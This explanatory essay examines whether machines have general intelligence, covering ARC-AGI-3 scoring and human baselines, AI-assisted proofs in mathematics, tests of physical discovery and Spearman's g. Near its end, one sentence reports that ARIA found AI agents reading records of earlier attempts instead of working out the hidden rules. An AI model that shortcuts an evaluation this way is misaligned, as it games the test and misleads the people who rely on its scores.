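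Suppose two systems become equally good at a new game, with value and skill both set at 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both needed experience of 0.2. The one that started with prior knowledge of 0.1 scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, while the one that started with 0.4 scores 0.6 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) = 1. A system that came with the complete solution would score zero however well it played, because it would have nothing left to work out. Irrelevant knowledge barely affects the score, so a language model loses very little for having read poetry before it learns to cross a maze.

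As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate exact scores on Chollet's. His practical substitute is a test of new tasks that require only "core knowledge", psychologists' term for assumptions people seem to be born with, such as that some things pursue goals.

### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

The first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and must work out the rule, such as every shape falling to the bottom, and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

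A harder set of puzzles followed in March 2025. People spend about five minutes on each one, compared with 30 seconds on the originals. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

These scores may exaggerate how well machines learn. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the third test, argues that leading models had probably trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 received one puzzle as bare numbers, without being told which colours they stood for. Its reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours used in the public puzzles.

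ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 short video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and can press a few keys or, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game waits for the player to move, so quick reflexes don't help, and the designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, published 25 of the games and kept the other 110 private. The private games are harder and have mostly different rules, which limits the benefit of practising on the public ones.

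One of the public games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to press keys to find out what moves, what blocks the way, and what completes a level. The game has nine levels, and as in all the games, the later ones require players to combine what they learned earlier. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model Astra approached the game when it could write and run code. Astra first wrote a program for finding routes through the maze, then added one for combat and another for predicting the patrols. A fourth program checked the predictions against what happened on the screen.

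The score for each level is the human baseline number of moves divided by the player's number of moves, with the result squared. If the baseline is 40 moves, a machine that takes 40 scores 100%, one that takes 80 scores 25%, and one that takes 400 scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns a little extra, which can make up for a weaker level in the same game. Later levels count for more. In a nine-level game, the first is worth 1/45 of the total and the last 9/45, so a player who fails only the last level can't score more than 80%.

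Under these rules, a machine can learn something and still score very low. If it matched the baseline on the first level of every six-level game and then got stuck, it would score less than 5%.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things. The machine figure is a score based on moves, while the human figure means that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. The designers revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people could finish, so the human figure was bound to be 100%.

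ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145, or 42%, got through every level. Some games were much harder than others:

| Public game | People who tried it | People who finished it |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. Participants typically tried about nine games each, so the 100% is the group's combined result, and nobody knows how well one person would do on all 135.

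Some people may have failed because they gave up. Participants were members of the public in San Francisco, who were paid at least $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished. They could spend 20 minutes or more on a game, but half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes. Leaving a confusing game for an easier one is a sensible way to earn bonuses, and we can't tell how many of those people would have succeeded if they had kept going. The organisers excluded participants who rushed through with hardly any effort.

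The baseline for moves has also changed. At launch it was the number of moves the second-best player took on each level. In April 2026 ARC Prize replaced this with the median among the people who completed the level, partly because luck could affect scores. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which route was shortest, and a wrong guess put the best total out of reach. A player could then score poorly just for being less lucky than the person who set the baseline.

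The change, together with a looser cap on extra credit, raised scores by only about half a percentage point at the time. But it moved "human level" on this test from nearly the best of about ten people to the middle of those who completed the level. People who got stuck or gave up don't affect the baseline. For example, only two people finished the last level of sp80, so the baseline for that level depends on those two.

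### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows how quickly the scores rose during 2026. It combines figures from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal.

| Month | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
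| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done surprisingly badly, OpenAI explained why the set-up mattered. The standard set-up at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the set-up also discarded the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two features it already used in ChatGPT, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

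Chollet accepts general-purpose settings like these if they are available to all customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejects software designed for the test, because its score partly reflects the designer's intelligence. Researchers built one such program after seeing three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a fourth game, but left it at 0% on a fifth.

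Preserving the reasoning also seems to make the comparison with people fairer, since people can remember what they were thinking a move ago. If someone with severe amnesia had to rely on notes and did badly, we would blame their memory before their ability to work out rules. ARC Prize still reports both scores because it believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard set-up.

Memory made more difference to Astra than extra thinking did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" in the set-up that preserves reasoning, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard set-up. The article also corrects the site's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7%, which was still a large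 improvement in two months.

### Fewer moves than people

With its reasoning preserved and its effort at maximum, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tended either to fail at a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people, even in games they could finish.

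This is strong evidence that a machine can learn an unfamiliar game from very little experience of it. Astra's lead is large enough that it might often have beaten the old baseline too, though ARC Prize doesn't report that comparison. As part of its method, Astra kept unusually compact notes. In one game it recorded in a single short line the turn, its position, that it was carrying nothing and that it was facing west.

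Counting only moves does favour the machines in one way. Participants were short of time and earned their bonuses by finishing games, so it often made sense for them to press a key and see what happened. A model can reason at length before each move without losing points. Neither the participants nor the models knew how the test would score them, but the models had no similar reason to hurry. The participants also had nothing to write on.

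Some systems go further and build a working simulation of the game, where they can test plans without adding to their move count. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent that keeps several possible models of a game and discards those that the record of play contradicts. In *Tycho* (2026), a system using Claude Opus 5 needed 61% fewer moves than the human baselines on the public games, but it called Claude about 18,700 times. We wouldn't conclude much from this comparison, just as we wouldn't if a chess player with a week for each move made fewer mistakes than one with five minutes for the whole game.

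Researchers could find out how much experience people need by giving them paper, plenty of time and a bonus for using few moves. Until someone does that, Astra's result shows only that it used fewer moves than people who had less reason to limit theirs.

### What the models already knew

In Chollet's formula, prior knowledge counts against a system as much as experience does, but the ARC-AGI-3 score includes only experience within the game. In 2019 he wrote that researchers shouldn't use this kind of test on systems that start with more knowledge than the test assumes. Language models start with far more. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read about 7 billion words in 80 years. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on roughly 15 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as much text.

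A defender of the test can reply that only relevant knowledge matters, and that the designers tried to keep it to a minimum by rejecting games that resembled one another or existing video games. But the human players brought more than core knowledge with them. Most adults in San Francisco know that keys usually move something on the screen, that games have levels and that a player can lose a life. One of Luria's villagers would have had to discover all this during the test, using moves that ARC Prize counted.

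Chollet also distinguishes knowledge about the world from ways of learning. He doesn't think a test should correct for the ways of learning that evolution gave people, because those are part of the intelligence the test is meant to measure. If training has taught a language model good ways to explore and test ideas, it seems fair to count these as part of the model's intelligence too. But knowledge and ways of learning can't be neatly separated, as Chollet admits, because knowing one thing often makes it easier to learn another.

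Practice on similar games would be a more serious problem. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could generate large numbers of imitation games and train their models on them. The private games would then be more familiar to a model than to a person who had just arrived at the testing centre. Developers don't publish all their training data, so outsiders can't rule this out.

The same paper claimed in the spring that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on how well the reasoner already knows the subject. The claim about people was always doubtful, because they do much better on Wason's problem when it is about underage drinkers instead of letters and numbers. The claim about machines now looks weaker too, because Astra learned games designed to make knowledge of any particular subject useless. This would be weak evidence, though, if Astra had practised on close imitations.

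Machines can also learn from far less material, but so far the results are much weaker. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the puzzles themselves. The network scored 44% on the first set of grid puzzles and 7% on the second. By late 2026, another small model trained from scratch had reached about 36% on the second set, according to Faisal. These systems started with less knowledge than any person who takes the test, whereas the machines that beat people at ARC-AGI-3 had, like those people, already learned an enormous amount.

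### Cost and energy

Astra's 99.9% score on the 55 private games cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 for each game they tried, plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished. If they finished 42% of the games they tried, as on the public games, each finished game cost about $35. On this rough estimate, Astra cost ten times as much as a person.

ARC Prize estimates that a brain running on 20 watts uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session. The price of using Astra also covers chips, staff and research, so comparing it with the brain's electricity alone is misleading and makes the difference in cost look much larger.

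A smaller system allows a better comparison. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% from an open model running for nine hours on one graphics card, with no internet access. If the card drew 600 watts throughout and the run covered 55 games, it used about 0.1 kilowatt-hours per game, about 30 times what a brain would use in the roughly ten minutes participants spent on each game. This comparison excludes the energy used to train the model and the energy a brain uses over the years of growing up.

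Costs also depend heavily on the method. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public version of the second set of grid puzzles, for less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle. Cost matters a great deal for whether a machine is worth using, but Chollet's measure concerns how efficiently a system uses information, not energy.

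### Short games and lasting learning

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't call the model AGI. OpenAI suggested in September that AGI had arrived or was close. The games in ARC Prize's test have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. Players also know when a level is over, while someone starting a business or bringing up a child gets no such signal. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, says the test measures "a very specific part of AGI". The organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

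In April, ARC Prize presented its human data as proof that "we do not yet have AGI". Within five months, a machine had closed the gap that the data was meant to show. The organisers' position is still consistent, because they had said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a machine was AGI. But if a score of 0.26% was evidence that machines couldn't learn unfamiliar tasks, then 100% is evidence that they can, at least when the tasks are short and self-contained.

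Much human learning takes far longer than one of these games. A new nurse is slow in the first week and much better after six months, partly through thousands of small corrections that nobody writes down. Researchers call this continual learning in machines. Language models usually learn in two separate ways. Training makes lasting changes to the network, while anything a model picks up during a task stays in its current text or in files it saves. Frieder's system, for example, saves the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and scripts it can reuse, but playing the test games doesn't change the network.

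A model's files can last for months, and people rely on written notes too, but notes may not preserve a skill. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953. He still got better over three days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though each day he didn't remember having done it before. A model with a fixed network and good files is in nearly the opposite position, since it has a record of its earlier work but must work out again how to use it each time.

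Chollet's formal definition also leaves out learning that carries over from one task to the next. For simplicity, it assumes that a system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, though he says researchers could extend it to cover lifelong learning. *Tycho* notes that the human data also can't show whether people improved from game to game during their 90 minutes, because the published records don't identify which games the same person played.

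## Can machines find out what no one has taught them?

Players win a game in ARC-AGI-3 by working out rules that the game's designer already knew. But scientists sometimes discover things that nobody knew, by asking questions that nobody had asked. If only people can do this, human reasoning is more general than machine intelligence in an important way, no matter how well machines play games.

### Galileo and the majority

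In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that only people can find out what no one has taught them. A language model learns to predict what people write, so its answer on any subject will tend to be the most common view in its training text. Most authors in Galileo's time put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so a model trained on their books would have contradicted him.

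On this view, people can reasonably believe something that most of the available evidence counts against, because they have a theory about why it should be true. *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, which disputes their conclusion, notes that Galileo's belief went against the scientific consensus but was tied to a causal theory. People can also use a theory to decide which new evidence to look for. Felin and Holweg's main example is heavier-than-air flight. In October 1903 The New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might be one to ten million years away. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. Their early gliders had produced less lift than the published tables predicted, so they had built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 wing shapes. A model trained on the books of 1900 could not have learned those measurements, because nobody had yet had a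 reason to make them.

This is a good account of what the Wrights did, but it compares machines with very unusual people. Most educated people in Galileo's time had read the same books and sided with the majority too. They also had a serious argument. If the Earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift slightly during the year, and nobody could detect a shift until 1838. Galileo's favourite proof, from the tides, was wrong. His better evidence came from a telescope, which a model limited to books doesn't have.

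The argument is also strongest against a model trained only to imitate. Developers now reward models for reaching correct answers, which can favor answers that differ from the usual ones.

### Einstein's leap

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction means working out what follows from premises, and induction means finding a general rule in many examples. Abduction means proposing an explanation for something surprising, as when someone sees a damp patch on the ceiling and suspects a leak upstairs. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap to a new theory.

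He studies the case of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and its one known failure was a tiny unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A program that learned by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. In 1907 Einstein instead imagined a man falling from a roof, who would not feel his own weight. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Anything the physicist let go of would seem to fall to the floor, just as on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration were the same thing, at least within a small region.

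Einstein needed eight more years to turn this idea into equations. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close, then rejected the right approach because of a mistaken assumption, which delayed the work by two years. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly do this later work, including finding the mistake, if someone gave it Einstein's starting assumptions. He thinks it couldn't have come up with those assumptions, because Einstein drew on the physical sensation of weight and a language model has only text. To remedy this, he suggests giving machines realistic simulated worlds in which they can act.

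Zahavy is right that the data didn't force the theory on anyone, but Einstein had clues other than wrong predictions. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with Einstein's 1905 theory, and Zahavy agrees that an AI might notice this sort of contradiction. Newton's theory also gave no reason why heavy and light things fall at the same rate. Experimenters had confirmed that they do to about one part in a billion, which is too exact a coincidence to leave unexplained.

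The part about sensation is less convincing. Everyone has felt their own weight, but the feeling has led hardly anyone to a theory of gravity. Einstein described how he reached the idea, but that doesn't show there is no other way to reach it. Zahavy also says that the grid puzzles in the first ARC tests require abduction, since they give too few examples for induction and no instructions for deduction. Machines now solve most such puzzles, so his claim must rest on the physical imagination that he says the puzzles leave out.

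### A network that predicted orbits

Zahavy cites an experiment from Harvard and MIT in which a network made excellent predictions without learning the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded their positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On solar systems that were not in its training data, it scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

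By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it a little further to report forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and had it fill in the rest. This should have been easy for a network that already predicted orbits by working out forces, but this network's answers were poor.

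They then repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that used the true masses, positions and speeds, the program found Newton's law every time.

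A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could work out the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore also gave the network two of the true forces in each test system, so it only had to account for the changing distance.

They tried a smaller version on three language models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, labelled only "outcome", and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor, though all three models could certainly have stated Newton's law. The models resemble the doctoral students who got the Linda problem wrong despite knowing the rule.

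*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the first network's failure partly to how it received its data. The Harvard and MIT team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with a separate label. The network had to learn from scratch which labels stood for neighbouring intervals, and never fully did. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary numbers instead. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own mistakes. Its internal activity then contained an almost perfect record of the size and shape of each ellipse. Johannes Kepler described orbits this way in 1609, without any law of force.

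Liu and colleagues then let the network see only the two most recent positions, and its internal activity matched the forces almost perfectly. A short formula helps explain why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time between positions)²

The first two terms give where the planet would be if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. The acceleration term accounts for gravity bending the path. A network given a long record of positions can continue the curve, but one given only two positions has to work out the acceleration.

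So this type of network can represent Newton's forces. But the people who chose the restriction already knew that Newton's mechanics needs only two positions, and they knew to look for forces inside the network, which did not output a law. The network with the longer record also predicted orbits more accurately, so predictive accuracy alone was no reason to prefer forces to ellipses.

### Fifteen centuries of epicycles

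Human astronomers also predicted the planets' positions for a long time without understanding why the planets moved as they did. In the second century AD, Ptolemy described each planet as moving on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moved round a larger one. Enough circles can match almost any path, so later astronomers could correct errors by adjusting the circles. Copernicus moved the sun to the centre in 1543 but kept epicycles. Kepler got rid of them, and Newton published his law of gravity in 1687.

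Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes a later example. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the substance thought to carry light, and found none. Many physicists still believed in the ether, and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink just enough to hide its effects. Einstein's 1905 theory did not need the ether.

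It would therefore be unfair to say that the orbit network lacked something human astronomers in general had. It also had much less to work with than Newton, who knew about falling objects, the tides and the moon and wanted one explanation for all of them. The idea of force is valuable because it applies to so much besides orbits, but the network was trained only on orbits. This excuses the network, but some people did eventually find the law, so a defender of machines still needs an example of a machine discovering something.

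### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Several examples now come from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. This can happen in much simpler equations. Suppose something accelerates at a rate equal to the square of its speed, starting from a speed of 1. Its speed reaches 10 after 0.9 seconds and 100 after 0.99 seconds, and grows without limit as the time approaches one second. Friction in a fluid works against this kind of runaway acceleration, which is part of what made the question so hard.

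In September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal AI system that breakdown can happen. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. The proof uses a smooth outside force, which the official prize question allows. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that breakdown can happen without such a force. They relied heavily on AI, and Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that this included Claude, which is made by Alpöge's employer, Anthropic.

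People contributed a good deal to this. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing breakdowns with rough forces, and Buckmaster and Alpöge built on their approach. Credit for September's proof is also disputed. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it.

In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a solver sets true-or-false switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. Trying every setting of 100 switches would take 2^100 attempts. According to the hypothesis, even the best method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of switches. The AI systems found methods whose running time grows more slowly. Anthropic says its model found the central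 method with no human input.

This result counts directly against Felin and Holweg. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis in many other proofs, so the answer from a model trained on their papers would probably have been that it was true. A machine nevertheless proved it false. A model can repeat the majority's opinion when asked and still find an argument that the majority is wrong.

The third result, on invariant subspaces, shows most clearly what the machine and the people each did. Mathematicians study rules that turn one infinite list of numbers into another, where the squares of the numbers in each list add up to a finite total. Doubling a list must double the result, and adding two lists must add their results. The rule also can't increase any list's length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares, by more than some fixed factor. One such rule moves every number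 one place to the right and puts a 0 in front, so that 1, ½, ¼ and so on becomes 0, 1, ½, ¼ and so on.

If a list starts with 0, this rule gives another list that starts with 0. The lists that start with 0 therefore form a smaller space, and the rule never takes a list out of it. Mathematicians call this an invariant subspace. The whole space and the list of all zeros don't count, and a subspace has to include any list that its members come ever closer to. The question was whether every rule of this kind has an invariant subspace. The answer is yes if the lists have a fixed number of entries, at least two, and the entries can be complex numbers. For endless lists, the question had been open for decades.

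In December 2026 Anthropic published a rule with no invariant subspace, which an internal Claude model had found. Go Check Yourself ran the formal proof through three separate proof checkers, and it passed all of them (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Earlier mathematicians had posed the problem and found similar rules for other kinds of space, and programmers had built the software that checks the proof, but the model found the argument that settled the question.

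### Proving a theorem and explaining the world

In all three cases, people had already posed the question so precisely that a computer could check the answer. In 1907, by contrast, nobody had set Einstein the problem of replacing Newton's gravity, and no program can certify that a theory is true of the world. Physicists have to test a theory against observations, which may fit more than one theory, as Eratosthenes' figures fit both a round Earth and a flat one with a nearby sun.

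Someone who thinks only people make fundamental discoveries can therefore accept all these proofs. On this view, machines are superb at answering our questions, but people still decide which questions are worth asking and invent the ideas needed to ask them.

The distinction is real but not sharp, since constructing a rule nobody had thought of takes invention as well as logic. Zahavy says mathematics also needs abductive leaps, but ones that start from formal structures instead of physical experience, and he limits his proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences. If machines can make such leaps in mathematics, they have no general inability to make them, though they might still be bad at making them about the physical world.

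### Worlds with altered physics

Researchers can test this by inventing a world with laws that appear in no textbook. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), an AI agent gets a limited number of rounds to experiment on simulated particles. It must then explain the hidden law in words and write a program that predicts new paths. Marking both answers makes sense because the orbit experiment produced good predictions without the right explanation. But the agent knows from the start that there is a law to find.

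Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put 12 language models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, and told them only to explore. The models could push, throw and lift things and build simple instruments. One version of the room had ordinary physics, and 14 others each had one altered law. In one altered room, two balls rose into the air whenever they were close together.

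A model's report counted as a discovery only if it stated the altered law in full, including when it applied, and supported every claim with recorded experiments. GPT-6 Astra did this in 16.7% of its attempts, and the other 11 models never did. The models failed for different reasons. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law in 16.7% of its attempts, but none of its reports had adequate evidence. Astra nearly always had evidence for its claims, but usually described only part of the law.

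Some models saw something odd and ignored it. In one room, a force drove a red ball northwards, but pushing or throwing anything briefly stopped the force. While preparing another experiment, Astra noticed the ball start moving again, dropped its plan and worked out the cause. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

When the researchers told Astra that the laws might be altered, asked it to find them and gave it a clue about each room, its success rate rose only to 28.6%, so noticing wasn't the only difficulty. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 didn't help, because Astra usually stopped after about 40. This is a poor result for a model that had beaten the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3. In that test a player always knows whether a level is finished, whereas in the altered rooms Astra had to decide for itself whether it had understood enough.

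These results are the best recent evidence that machines are weak at open-ended discovery, but Yang and colleagues tested no people. Many people would probably ignore the red ball too, and few would work out the exact length of the pause. The scores also show that at least one machine can sometimes notice a strange event, choose to investigate it and establish a law that nobody had taught it.

### A model that has never heard of relativity

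Hassabis has proposed a much harder test. In Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggests training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He says a system that could do this would be AGI.

In 1907 Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and he returned to it in a 1911 paper. A model trained on everything up to 1911 could therefore read about the leap that Zahavy thinks machines can't make, and would mainly have to do the later work that he thinks they could. A test of the leap itself would need training text that stops before the end of 1907.

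Several groups have begun training models only on old texts. *Introducing talkie* describes the largest its developers know of, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They also trained a conversational version without using modern chat transcripts. The 1931 cutoff is too late to test whether a model could discover relativity on its own, but researchers could test the model on later discoveries.

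Another project, GPT-1900, trains a model on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained further with rewards for working out why the physics in those texts fails to explain certain observations. One is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal in a way that the wave theory of light can't explain. But the developer chose the observations knowing that they had led to quantum theory, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzles, most of which led nowhere.

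A failure by talkie or GPT-1900 would prove little, because both were trained on so little text. Meta trained Llama 3 on nearly 60 times as much text as talkie and almost 700 times as much as GPT-1900. There may not be enough old writing to close the gap.

A success could also mislead, because a wrongly dated book or a modern introduction to an old one could give away the answer. ARIA (2026), a British research agency that tests AI agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules, found that agents sometimes looked through the records of earlier attempts, if they could reach them, instead of working out the rules. People can also give away the answer without meaning to. If a model produced 10,000 theories of gravity and a physicist picked out the one that resembled Einstein's, much of the achievement would be the physicist's. A fair test would require the model to choose its best theory and specify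 what observation would support it before anyone commented.

A machine that passed a fair version of this test would be very impressive, but passing would still be a strange requirement for general intelligence, since hardly any human could do it.

### A round-Earth version

Such a test could also use the Earth's shape, since the basic evidence needs no advanced mathematics, but a model limited to Greek texts from before the discovery would have very little training text. Homer's two epics and Herodotus' history come to about 400,000 words, and talkie was trained on more than half a million times as much. Many more Chinese books survive from before the Jesuits arrived, and they include Yixing's report that the celestial pole gets higher as a traveller goes north. These would still be a small fraction of talkie's training text, and the researchers would have to remove any passages influenced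 by Buddhist or Muslim astronomers.

Removing the answer from modern text would be harder still, since time zones, satellites and flight routes all depend on it.

A simulated world would avoid these problems, but it couldn't copy the Earth, because any modern model would guess that the ground was a sphere. The researchers would need to choose the world's shape at random from a set that included unfamiliar ones. On a world that curves from north to south but not from east to west, for example, the celestial pole would climb as a traveller went north, as it does on Earth. But people far to the east and west would see a lunar eclipse at the same time of day, whereas on a sphere their local times would differ by hours. A model would have to compare both kinds of observation to tell the two worlds apart.

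The researchers should also give the model a job like that of the ancient astronomers, who kept the calendar and predicted eclipses, instead of asking it about the Earth's shape. They should give it rough measurements of distance and let it send out travellers. They could then record whether it ever raised the question of the Earth's shape, what it measured to find out, and whether it could explain why nobody fell off.

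Some of the worlds would have to be flat, to catch a model that reports a hidden curve in every world. This risk is real, because in the room with ordinary physics, Yang and colleagues' judge rejected 36% of the models' reports for claiming altered laws that didn't exist or giving explanations that the evidence didn't support.

People should take the same test, in the same unfamiliar worlds and with the same time and tools. If most of them kept the calendar for weeks without asking what shape the ground was, we could hardly fault a machine for not asking either.

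## Is general intelligence one ability that can be measured?

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single ability, which he called g, contributed to performance on all of them. Psychologists were using "general intelligence" in this sense long before chatbots existed, and it is different from the ability to do many kinds of task. If Spearman was right, and if machines have something similar to g, we could rank people and machines by measuring it.

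### What g summarises

A correlation is a measure of how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 if there is no such tendency. Across a wide range of mental tests, the average correlation in people is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. This invented table fits that pattern:

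| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | | |
| Shape puzzles | 0.56 | 0.49 | |
| Memory for digits | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

We can reproduce the table from one number for each test: 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.7 for shape puzzles and 0.6 for memory. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their numbers, which for vocabulary and arithmetic is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Each number is the test's correlation with g. Squaring it gives the share of the differences in people's scores on that test that g accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary and 36% for memory. This share averages about half across these four tests, and in real studies the average is usually 40% to 50%.

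So g is a good summary of the scores and helps predict how people will do at school and at work. But we can't tell from the table why the scores are correlated. Spearman thought the cause was a kind of mental energy. In 1916 another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that the same correlations could appear without any single ability causing them.

Suppose the brain has 100 small processes, and being good at one of them has nothing to do with being good at any other. Each test depends on a random selection of these processes, all weighted equally: 64 for vocabulary, 49 for arithmetic, 49 for shape puzzles and 36 for memory. Vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 31.4 processes on average, and people who are good at the shared processes will tend to do well on both tests. The correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of 64 × 49, or about 31.4 ÷ 56 = 0.56. The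 other pairs also match the table. One ability and a hundred unrelated ones can therefore produce the same correlations.

Abilities may also help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more words and can follow harder arithmetic problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes g as a well-established statistical pattern from g as the disputed cause of that pattern. The psychologist Steven Pinker compares g to horsepower, which is a meaningful measure of a car but doesn't explain how the car moves.

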